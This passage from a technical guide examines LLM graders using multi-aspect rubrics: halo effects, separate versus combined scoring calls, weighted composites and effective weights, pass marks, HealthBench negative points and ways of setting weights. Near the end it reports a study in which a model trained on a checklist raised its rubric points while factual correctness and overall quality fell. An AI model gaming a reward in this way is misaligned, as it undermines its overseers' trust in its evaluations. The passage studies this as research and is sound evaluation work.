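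They also measured how far the aspect scores explain the grader's own overall verdict, which they call *schematic adherence*. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation. A regression predicts the overall verdict $o_i$ on answer $i$ from its aspect scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{ik}$:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

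The result is $R^2$, the share of the variation in verdicts that the aspect scores account for. A second regression adds squares and products of the aspect scores, in case the grader combines them in a more complicated way, and the higher of the two values counts. Both regressions use the best-fitting weights, so a low value means that no set of weights would reproduce the verdicts well, which is a much more serious problem than having chosen the wrong weights.

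The scores each grader gave on the named aspects explained about 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini ($R^2 = 0.74$), but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B ($R^2 = 0.10$).

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* treats the unexplained variance as the influence of factors outside the rubric. That reading may be too strong, because a grader whose verdicts vary at random from run to run would also have a low $R^2$, even if nothing outside the rubric affected it.

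If one general impression produced both the aspect scores and the overall verdict, the aspect scores would correlate highly with each other and predict the verdict well. DeepSeek-R1-32B's aspect scores correlated highly but did not predict its verdicts well, so whatever the scores have in common mostly does not decide the verdicts. This is a reason for the organization in the running example to compute the total with a formula instead of asking the grader for an overall score and assuming that it follows from the aspect scores.

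### Do graders show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli tested this in August 2026 with a much larger study. The hypotheses and most of the rules for deciding them were set before the main data was collected. The study used 2,377 student essays, with 1,400 in English and 977 in Portuguese written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded the Portuguese essays, and eleven of them graded the English ones after a provider withdrew access to the twelfth. Each model graded each essay it was given at least three times. The project took more than 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

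In the planned comparison, the model graders seemed to show more halo than trained human raters. The model graders averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays, with individual graders between 0.15 and 0.49, while the human raters averaged 0.15 on two sets of English essays. The difference exceeded the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance, but only by 0.016.

However, the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, on different aspects. The human average also combined two very different results, with halo between 0 and 0.07 in one set of essays and 0.26 in the other. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven graders score the two English sets on the same aspects as the human raters, and fitted one model per set to the scores from both.

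| English essays | Halo in the graders | Median grader | Halo in the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The direction reversed, and no grader in either set showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. Sunkavalli gives this check priority over the planned comparison but still calls the question unresolved because the check came after the first result was known.

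The human raters' halo rose from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the graders were added to the statistical model, although the human scores had not changed. This is probably because, with eleven graders and only two people in the model, the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflects the graders' view. If a person likes an essay more than the graders do, their scores are higher than predicted on every aspect, which looks like halo. The same effect would also explain why the human scores on the Portuguese essays had a halo of 0.48, nearly as high as the worst grader's. The check therefore removes the evidence that graders are worse than trained people, but doesn't show that they are better.

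### One call or a separate call for each aspect

If a shared impression links the scores, grading each aspect in its own call may weaken the link. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper graders on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six graders. The original plan did not include this test either.

Anchoring can't explain the remaining 0.16, since a separate call contains no earlier scores. Separate calls also give each aspect its own random variation. That alone would make the aspects less alike without making any score more accurate, so the reduction isn't necessarily an improvement. Sunkavalli's graders had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the scores. Graders that reason about each aspect in turn might gain less from separate calls.

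Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured accuracy instead of halo. They ran three graders on 1,021 texts from seven benchmarks, including chemistry answers, essays by language learners, chatbot replies and conversations. They tested each grader with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric in one call. The first method took 5,003 requests, one for each pair of text and criterion, and the second took 1,021, one for each text.

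| Grader | Cost with separate calls | Cost with the whole rubric | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | +1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | +0.3 points |

Grading each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as grading them together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. This is partly because a grader writes an explanation for every criterion either way, and the text a model writes accounts for most of the cost. Some providers also charge less for instructions that many requests repeat.

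Accuracy hardly depended on the method. Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons, one for each grader on each of nine sets of texts. Only four showed a clear difference. Two favored the whole rubric, by about 6 points each, both on the learner essays, and two favored the other method. Without those essays, the overall gains for Luna and Gemini became slight losses. Where accuracy rose on the essays, scores were also less harsh, so the graders may have come closer to how harshly humans score without getting better at telling good essays from bad ones.

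Accuracy changed more for single aspects than the averages suggest. When Luna graded the learner essays with the whole rubric, its share of exactly correct scores rose from 13% to 31% for syntax and from 12% to 26% for vocabulary, but fell from 45% to 33% for cohesion. Across all the texts, changing the method altered 24% of Luna's verdicts, compared with 14% when identical whole-rubric requests were repeated for a sample of the texts. The two methods therefore give noticeably different scores for individual texts, although neither is more accurate overall. Some of the difference may be due to the eight days between the runs.

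Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, added a middle option, in which the grader scores one aspect at a time within a single conversation. They used 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language, which human assessors had scored from 1 to 10 on nine aspects. GPT-4o's overall agreement with one of the human assessors was 0.17 when it scored all nine aspects at once, 0.17 when it scored them in turn, and 0.24 when it scored them in separate calls. The improvement fits with anchoring, because the grader can see its earlier scores in the first two cases but not in the third. Gemini 1.5 did not improve with separate calls, and its agreement with the same assessor was 0.11, 0.11 and 0.10.

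Scoring each aspect in a separate call seems worth the extra cost when someone will compare the aspect scores, for example to tell a writer that a report is clear but not actionable. The evidence that separate calls bring scores closer to human scores is much weaker.

### Which aspects graders judge well

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models grade the SummEval summaries, with a separate prompt for each aspect. Agreement with human experts was highest for consistency, at 0.726. For fluency, agreement was low and sometimes negative, which means worse than chance. The models' repeated runs also agreed with each other least on fluency.

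Agreement among the experts helps to explain such results. It was 0.798 for consistency, 0.588 for fluency and only 0.398 for relevance, which limits how closely any grader could match the experts on relevance. The experts agreed moderately well on fluency, but the graders still didn't match their scores. Lee and colleagues found that SummEval's raters often did not follow the written definition of fluency, which may be part of the reason.

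It also matters which people provide the scores. SummEval includes ratings by both experts and crowd workers, and agreement between the two groups was at most 0.247 on any aspect. A grader that matched the experts perfectly would therefore do poorly if it were judged against the crowd workers' ratings.

The literature reviews allow a comparison across more aspects. For each aspect, the table shows GPT-4o's average agreement with three human assessors, then the assessors' average agreement with each other. GPT-4o graded in separate calls.

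| Aspect | GPT-4o and assessors | Assessors with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of material | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Integration of material and citation | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Grammar and sentence structure | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Academic vocabulary | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Content and clarity of ideas | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Coherence (flow of ideas) | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Cohesion (use of connectors) | 0.07 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o's agreement with the assessors on the first five aspects was fairly close to their agreement with each other, which was low. Its agreement on coherence and cohesion was far lower than theirs. Some of this gap comes from harsh scoring, since GPT-4o's average for connectors was 6.0, while the assessors' averages were between 7.2 and 8.1. The agreement measure penalizes consistently lower scores even if the texts are ranked correctly, so adjusting for GPT-4o's harshness might close part of the gap.

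Creative writing is even harder to grade. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared one open model with human raters on 11 aspects of short stories. For the 100 stories by human writers, the highest rank correlation between the model's scores and the human scores was 0.31, for elaboration, while creativity had 0.23 and surprise 0.01. For the 100 stories by AI systems, the model gave every story a 5 on six of the aspects, so correlations with human scores can't be calculated for those six.

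That study also shows that aspect scores can be distinct without being valid. When people scored the stories, creativity correlated with all ten other aspects, especially novelty, originality and surprise. The model's creativity scores were more distinct, correlating less with the other aspects and not at all with surprise or usefulness. But they correlated most with elaboration, so the model seems to have counted detail as creativity. The clustering of its scores at the top of the scale would also have weakened the correlations.

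In these studies, graders do best when they can check a text against something definite, such as an article or a set of sources, or when the quality is visible on the page, as elaboration is. They do worst when judging a text's effect on a reader. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports a similar division. The low correlations with experts came mostly from open-ended counseling and from clinical texts graded on several aspects at once, and the high ones from tasks such as scoring clinical skills. Fluency is an exception to the pattern, because it is visible on the page but the graders still failed on it in SummEval.

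### Actionability and readability

Few studies seem to have directly tested actionability as a graded aspect. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Makarova and colleagues, who needed to judge whether comments on a student's essay were useful. They had a model extract each problem that a comment mentioned and answer three yes-or-no questions about it: whether the comment pointed to a specific part of the essay, whether it contained a suggestion, and whether it gave a concrete correction, meaning one that the student could apply without further thought.

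By these definitions, "Some sentences could be a bit shorter" is a suggestion but not a concrete correction, and "The first sentence of the paper is confusing" is neither. Two annotators independently labeled at least 200 samples, and the model's answers matched their agreed labels well. This suggests that a grader can recognize the visible parts of actionability, like the owners and deadlines in the factory report's checklist.

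It is harder to judge whether the advice is right. Wang, Makarova and colleagues also had the model check whether the problems that human assessors had corrected were really in the essays. They reviewed ten cases in which the model had found no such problem, and in six of them the problem was there. The model's overall error rate was much lower than six in ten, because they reviewed only cases it had rejected. The result still matters for the factory report, because a recommendation to replace the belt by Friday has an action and a deadline, and would score well even if the real fault were in the motor.

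Older formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease compute readability from the average length of sentences and words. They always give the same text the same score, and a grammar mistake can't affect that score unless it changes a length. This means they can miss changes that make a text harder to read. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' edits swaps neighboring words, which produces phrases such as "buy a and tablet". The lengths stay the same, so the formula would rate the scrambled text as just as readable as the original, while a language model grader might notice the difference. Published comparisons between graders and these formulas are hard to find, so how much a grader adds in practice is an open question.

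A grader's readability score can reflect how predictable the text is instead of how easy it is to read. Stureborg and colleagues compared fluency scores with perplexity, which is low for text that a model can easily predict. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 had an average perplexity of 6.0, and those it scored 3 averaged 7.9. The gap was much smaller for the experts' scores, with averages of 6.4 and 7.0. Predictable text may be easier to read, so this pattern alone could be harmless.

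The results for the original news articles are harder to excuse. Articles whose summaries GPT-4 scored 5 for fluency had an average perplexity of 7.1, compared with 8.5 for those whose summaries it scored 3. The experts' scores showed no such pattern. GPT-4's fluency score for a summary was apparently related to how familiar the original article was, which should not affect the score. In the running example, a clearly written report on an unusual machine might lose points for readability because of its subject.

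## What does a weighted total measure?

Once the grader has scored each aspect, the program combines the scores into a weighted total:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i x_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for aspect $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $k$ is the number of aspects. Statisticians call a weighted total like this a composite. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, stress that a composite of this kind only summarizes several measurements for people making a decision, and does not estimate a hidden quantity. Several thermometers in a room all measure one temperature, so their average comes closer to it. Descriptiveness, actionability and readability are different things, so a report has no true total apart from somebody's view of how much each matters.

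### What the formula assumes

Adding scores makes sense only if their scales are comparable. The creative problem-solving test described earlier scored originality from 0 to 16 and several other aspects from 1 to 5. With equal weights, originality could move the total four times as far as any of those aspects. A program can convert every score to a scale from 0 to 1, but a shared range doesn't make the levels equivalent. For example, most reports may earn a 4 for readability while only the best earn a 4 for actionability.

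The formula also treats all steps on a scale as equal. *Autorubric* lets the designer avoid this by giving each level its own value between 0 and 1. With equal steps, levels 3 and 4 are worth 0.5 and 0.75, and reports X and Y both get 0.70, which corresponds to 3.8 on the original scale. Suppose the organization decides that a 3 for actionability is worth only 0.3, because advice without owners or deadlines is of little use, and that a 4 is worth 0.8. X then gets 0.62 and Y gets 0.72, although the grader's scores and the weights have not changed.

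The third assumption is that a strength in one aspect can make up for a weakness in another. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain that the ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange. In the running example, one point of actionability offsets two points of readability, which is why X and Y tie. By the same arithmetic, a report Z with 4 for descriptiveness, 5 for actionability and 1 for readability also gets 3.8, even though hardly anyone could get through its excellent advice.

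Some real scoring rules allow odder trade-offs. In *REVIEWGROUNDER*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a model grade reviews of scientific papers. It gives up to 2 points for each of seven aspects and deducts up to 2 points for false or contradictory claims. A review with severe false claims can still get 12 of the 14 possible points, and it loses no more for those claims than it would for a complete lack of constructive tone.

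If nobody states how much each quality counts against the others, there may be no answer to which text is better. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two replies to a question about getting to a campus. The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The second picks a single option and is very short. If each of the first reply's two strengths has a weight of 0.35 and each of the second's has a weight of 0.15, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result.

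Likewise, Y scores higher than X only if actionability has more than twice the weight of readability, so a rubric that specifies only that actionability matters more doesn't determine which report is better.

A grader asked for an overall verdict may fill this gap without saying so. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact results of two texts on five yes-or-no criteria, and told them not to name a winner if each text was better on at least one criterion. With reasoning turned off, the models still named one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. Whenever a model chose the same text in both orders, that text had won on more criteria, although the instructions forbade deciding by that count. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the instructions only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a missing trade-off. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged actual texts under a rubric that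 gave none, it did not state its own assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. A formula at least states the trade-off, so other people can object to it.

Even an agreed formula may not reproduce a particular person's judgment. Pan and colleagues also studied human ratings of pairs where one text was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The overall verdict contradicted the criterion scores in 0.6% of cases when the same person gave both, and in 28.8% when the scores were averages from other raters. No choice of positive weights could have prevented these disagreements, because any positive weights give the text with the better scores a higher total.

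### Nominal and effective weights

The weights in the formula are *nominal weights*. They determine how far a total moves when one score changes by a point, but not how much each aspect contributes to the differences between reports' totals. If every report gets a 4 for descriptiveness, that aspect contributes nothing to those differences, whatever its weight.

The variance of the totals, which is their average squared distance from the mean, measures how much they differ. A report's distance from the mean total is the weighted sum of its distances from the mean on each aspect:

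$$T - \bar{T} = \sum_i w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Squaring the right-hand side produces a squared term for each aspect and a product for each pair of aspects. Averaging over all the reports then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the scores for aspect $i$. The covariance of two aspects is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so it is zero if they are uncorrelated.

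Suppose the scores in the running example are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0:

| Aspect | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.0256 | 24% |
| Actionability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 38% |
| Readability | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 38% |

Readability causes as much of the variance as actionability with half the weight, because its scores are twice as spread out.

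The last column shows the *effective weights*. Paruolo and colleagues give the general definition, which comes from psychometric work in the 1960s:

$$e_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i x_i,\, T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Effective weights add up to one and split each covariance term equally between the two aspects involved. They can be negative, so they are not always true shares. If descriptiveness and readability had a correlation of −0.9 in this example, the effective weight of descriptiveness would be about −7%, and reports with higher descriptiveness scores would tend to have slightly lower totals.

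Positive correlations are more common in practice. If descriptiveness and actionability have a correlation of 0.6, each contributes an extra $0.16 \times 0.20 \times 0.6 = 0.0192$ to the total variance, which rises from 0.1056 to 0.144. Readability's share falls to 28%, although readability itself hasn't changed.

An obvious remedy is to *standardize* the scores first, by subtracting each aspect's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. All the standard deviations are then 1:

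| Scores | Descriptiveness | Actionability | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weights | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Original, uncorrelated | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Original, correlation of 0.6 | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| Standardized, uncorrelated | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Standardized, correlation of 0.6 | 46% | 46% | 7% |

When standardized aspect scores are uncorrelated, their contributions to the variance of the total are proportional to the squares of their weights. Contributions of 40%, 40% and 20% therefore require weights of about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, rather than 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

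Correlations between scores distort the result further. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who ranks staff by the average of their standardized scores for publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with either, the squared correlation with the average is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that the formula makes publications almost dispensable, although it appears to weight all three equally.

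Standardizing also changes how much a point on one aspect counts relative to a point on another. With the standard deviations above, one point of actionability becomes two standard units and one point of readability becomes one. A point of actionability then counts as much as four points of readability instead of two, and Y moves ahead of X. The result also depends on the other reports, since adding badly written ones would change the mean and spread of readability. And if a grader gives almost every report the same score for an aspect, dividing by the very small standard deviation turns the few different scores, possibly just random variation between runs, into large differences.

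Whether the organization should correct a mismatch between nominal and effective weights depends on its cause. If reports really differ most in readability, readability should account for much of the difference between their totals, and the nominal weights are working as intended. The mismatch is a problem if the grader causes it, for example by using the whole scale for readability but only scores of 3 and 4 for descriptiveness.

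Overlap between aspects is harder to defend. Suppose the organization adds "clarity" as a fourth aspect with a weight of 0.2, reduces the first two weights to 0.3, and the grader always gives clarity and readability the same score. The quality behind both now has a weight of 0.4 and contributes four times as much to the variance as before. Partial overlap has a similar but weaker effect, whether the aspects are truly related or a halo effect links their scores.

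Beauducel and Kock propose correcting the weights using the correlations between aspects, so that each aspect's squared correlation with the total has the intended relative size. For standardized scores with a correlation of 0.6 between descriptiveness and actionability, the new weights are roughly 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36. Readability needs the largest weight because it is not correlated with the other two aspects.

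Beauducel and Kock argue that if people have good reasons for their weights, accidents of the data shouldn't alter them. But the correction changes the rate of exchange between aspects, and the organization may have had reasons for that rate. The correction can also go badly wrong when two aspects are nearly identical. If their correlation is 0.93 and one is meant to contribute twice as much as the other, the less important aspect gets a negative weight, so improving it would lower the total. Merging the two aspects would be safer.

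Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. They found that a component's stated importance often differed greatly from its measured influence. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the stated importance.

### Other ways to combine the scores

A *weighted geometric mean* multiplies the scores instead of adding them, using the weights as exponents:

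$$G = \prod_i x_i^{w_i}$$

A score far below the others lowers this mean more than a score equally far above them raises it. The *minimum* is the lowest aspect score. A *pass mark* is a score that one or more aspects must reach before the weighted total counts.

Ding (2026), in *ADARUBRIC*, gives formulas for all three in a system that grades AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Ding applies the geometric mean and the minimum to an agent's successive steps on one aspect, but the same ideas work across aspects:

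| Rule | X (4, 3, 5) | Y (4, 4, 3) | Z (4, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 3.73 | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| Minimum | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted total if every aspect is at least 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Rejected |
| Weighted total if actionability is at least 4 | Rejected | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The weighted total suits a ranking in which the organization would accept the trade-offs between aspects, as it might between X and Y. The geometric mean suits cases where balance matters but no single low score should rule a text out. However, the geometric mean depends on where the scale starts. If the organization numbered the same five levels from 0 to 4, Z's readability would be 0 and so would its geometric mean. The weighted totals would all fall by one point, so the tie would remain.

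Ding recommends using the lowest aspect score as the total for safety-critical work, where one failure is disqualifying. This is a poor rule for ranking ordinary reports, because the total depends only on the weakest score. X would tie with a report that scored 3 on every aspect.

Pass marks work well for requirements that a text must meet but doesn't need to exceed. Without them, a high total can hide a failure on one aspect. In Ding's example, an agent scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning, and its total of 3.8 passes an overall cut-off of 3.5. On a scale that ends at 5, a high enough cut-off on the total can prevent this, although Ding argues that none can. However, the cut-off may have to be very high. In the running example, a report with 2 for readability can reach 4.4, so only a cut-off above 4.4 would guarantee at least a 3 for readability, and it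 would also reject X and Y.

Ding also tested pass marks for choosing training examples. A model trained on examples that passed on every aspect completed 27.8% of a set of web tasks, compared with 24.0% using a cut-off on the total score and 21.7% with no filter. The separate pass marks kept fewer examples, but an even stricter combination of filters reached only 26.9%, so strictness alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

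Labelling a requirement as essential doesn't make it a condition of passing when the score is a weighted total. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which people mark some requirements for research reports as "must have", and the grader sees the label. The score is still the weighted share of requirements met, so a report can make up for missing a "must have" by meeting enough optional requirements.

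In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tried a softer gate on seven aspects of a reasoning step, each scored from 0 to 1. The step's score is the weighted mean if logic and factual support both reach 0.5, and otherwise the lower of those two. A step with 0.1 for factual support and perfect scores on everything else would get 0.1, although its weighted mean with their weights is 0.82.

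This gate made no detectable difference when Zhang and colleagues used it as a training reward. They had somewhat more success when they restricted how the grader chose between answers. The grader could override the most common answer only if its own choice appeared word for word in the source documents and the common answer did not. The full method, which also allowed some corrections, got 17.3% of 300 questions exactly right, compared with 15.7% for the unrestricted grader, a difference of five questions.

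Any pass mark makes the total jump when a score crosses it. If the pass mark is 3 and a report's true level is close to 3, a one-point change between runs can make the difference between a respectable total and none.

### Checklists with negative points

Checklists can subtract points for harmful content as well as award them for useful content. In HealthBench, each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the rule for one conversation:

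$$s = \frac{\sum_j p_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator includes only positive points, so a perfect answer gets 1 and a harmful one can fall below 0.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an answer about a hemophilia patient whose joint keeps bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling despite treatment:

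| Criterion | Points | Met | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to restore blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives specific doses of the missing clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The score is −3/25, or −0.12. One omission counts twice, because the answer misses 10 points and also loses 10. If the answer had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The double counting may be deliberate for emergencies, but anyone reading only the point values would underestimate how much that sentence affects the score.

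HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations, then raises the average to 0 if it is negative. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same order for the related HealthBench Professional. Ravichandran and colleagues' published code instead raises each negative score to 0 before averaging. For two answers with scores of −0.12 and 0.68, HealthBench's method gives 0.28 and their code gives 0.34. This difference could matter in their paper, which compares their company's medical assistant with published scores for other models.

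How a formula treats avoided harms matters even more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (whose rule, described earlier, gives credit for each bad property an answer avoids) reports HealthBench results under both systems. The same model gets 0.212 under the official rule and 0.474 under the other. If $P$ is the sum of the positive points and $N$ the sum of the negative points without their minus signs, a score of $s$ under the official rule becomes

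$$\frac{sP + N}{P + N}$$

For the hemophilia answer this is $(-3 + 10)/35 = 0.20$. An answer with nothing useful and nothing harmful gets 0 under the official rule but can get a fair number of points under the other.

Some checklists combine negative points with graded scores. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and multiplies the score by the criterion's weight. For example, scores of 4 and 2 on criteria with weights of 10 and 5 earn 50 of a possible 60 points. A score of 3 on a bad property with a weight of −10 subtracts 30, which leaves 20 out of 60, or 33.3 on a scale of 100.

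These formulas all miss any quality that the checklist leaves out, and they barely count one that has little weight. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, about 90% of the checklist's weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. Training on the checklist raised the share of points earned from 29% to 43%. Three graders then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the checklist. Completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8 and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9.

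### Missing verdicts

When a grader can't judge a criterion, or the criterion doesn't apply, *Autorubric* allows the verdict "cannot assess". The program can then skip the criterion, which removes it from both the points earned and the points available, or keep it and assign it a fixed value, such as zero.

When a grader decides that a criterion doesn't apply, each remaining criterion counts for more. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the criteria that apply. One answer fully met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 2.5/7, or 35.7 points. If the grader had decided that two of the omitted criteria didn't apply, the same answer would have scored 2.5/5, or 50 points.

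When the denominator contains only positive points, as it does in HealthBench and usually in *Autorubric*, skipping a negative criterion removes a possible penalty without changing the denominator. If a rubric has only negative criteria left, there are no positive points to divide by, so *Autorubric* starts the score at 1 and subtracts the share of the penalties incurred.

Skipping a weighted aspect means dividing the sum of the other weighted scores by the sum of their weights. If the grader can't assess X's readability, X's total becomes $(1.6 + 1.2)/0.8 = 3.5$. If it can't assess X's actionability, the total becomes $(1.6 + 1.0)/0.6 = 4.3$, and X would then beat Y because its weakest aspect was left out. Skipping is reasonable when the reason for the missing score is unrelated to quality, such as a file that failed to load. If the grader can't judge actionability because the recommendations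 are too vague to interpret, a low score would be fairer.

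## Where should the weights come from, and do they matter?

The organization in the running example could have chosen its weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in a meeting. A designer can also give every aspect the same weight, ask a model for weights, or calculate them from data. This choice determines whether report X or report Y comes first, but it usually changes little across a large set of texts.

### Equal weights and expert weights

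Many checklists give every criterion the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two ways this can go wrong. In the first example, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than one that gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, because the style criteria outnumber the factual one. In the second, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation, so a thin answer that makes the recommendation scores higher than a more informative one.

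Both problems come partly from the checklist. Merging the duplicate criteria and dropping the one for a friendly closing would mostly fix them without any weights.

Experts can also set the weights, as they do in HealthBench, and other people can examine their reasons. Yang and colleagues object that expert weights are expensive and hard to scale, which is true when every question has its own checklist. The objection is weaker for an organization that grades every report on the same three aspects, because it only has to set the weights once.

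### Weights that a model assigns

In *DnA-Eval*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a model choose new weights for every question. The model received the question but not the answers, and gave each aspect a percentage of a total of 100. It then scored two answers on each aspect, and ordinary code calculated the weighted totals. On one set of 80 chatbot questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 59% of the time with this method and 42% of the time when it gave overall scores directly.

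The weights varied sensibly with the task. For math questions, all four models gave more weight to accuracy and less to creativity than they did for writing tasks. But on two of the four benchmarks, the models disagreed with people about the aspects' order of importance more than people disagreed with each other. The main experiments also didn't test equal weights, so the improvement could have come entirely from scoring the aspects separately.

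A model may propose different weights each time it is asked. According to *FS-Researcher* (2026), *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test of AI systems that write research reports, has its grader propose weights for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability several times per task, then uses the mean. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't help if the model consistently gives an aspect too much weight. *DeepResearch Bench* reports a strong correlation between its final scores and human judgments, but this is weak evidence that the weights are right, because the scores also depend on the criteria and on a comparison with a reference report.

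Task-specific weights are fair when all the competing texts answer the same task. If the organization had a model generate new weights for every report, it would rank X and Y with different formulas. Ding's system avoids this by generating aspects and weights once for each type of task and reusing them.

### Weights fitted to human scores

If people have given some of the texts overall scores, a program can learn to predict those scores by combining the aspect scores. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) did this for conversations with an IT help assistant. Professional annotators rated each conversation from 1 to 4 for overall satisfaction and answered eight narrower questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations. GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions.

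A small neural network then learned to predict the annotators' answers from the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to every possible answer. The network is more flexible than a weighted total because the effect of one aspect can depend on the others. It also learned adjustments for individual annotators, who differ in what they value and how they use the scale.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations and tested it on 223 real ones:

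| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error in points | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same score, adjusted for each annotator | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine answers | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Always guessing the average would have given a typical error of 0.82, which is smaller than the error of GPT-3.5's own overall score. Asking the eight narrower questions clearly helped. The network did much better, with a correlation of 0.72, when it also received each annotator's own answers to those questions. Much of the remaining error therefore came from GPT-3.5's aspect scores and not from the way the network combined them.

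Fitted weights show how useful each score is for prediction, not how important the quality is. Removing the question about efficiency cut the network's correlation from 0.35 to 0.16, even though GPT-3.5's answers to that question had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's answers. Those answers evidently contained something useful for prediction, but it probably wasn't efficiency. An organization that wants to reward actionability should choose its weight directly rather than take it from a fitted formula.

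### Weights that discount overlap

Correlated aspects have more influence on a total than their weights suggest. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, reduce this influence without using any human scores. They transform the scores so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and then add them with equal weights. In terms of the original scores, this amounts to

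$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of covariances between the criteria and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

Suppose the three aspects in the running example have the same spread, descriptiveness and actionability have a correlation of 0.6, and readability is uncorrelated with both. The first two aspects each get $1/\sqrt{1.6} = 0.79$ and readability gets 1. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.39. Readability now has the largest weight only because it correlates least with the other aspects.

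The method also leaves some double counting. If descriptiveness and actionability were almost identical, together they would still get 59% of the weight. Equal weights would give them 67%, and treating them as one aspect would give them 50%.

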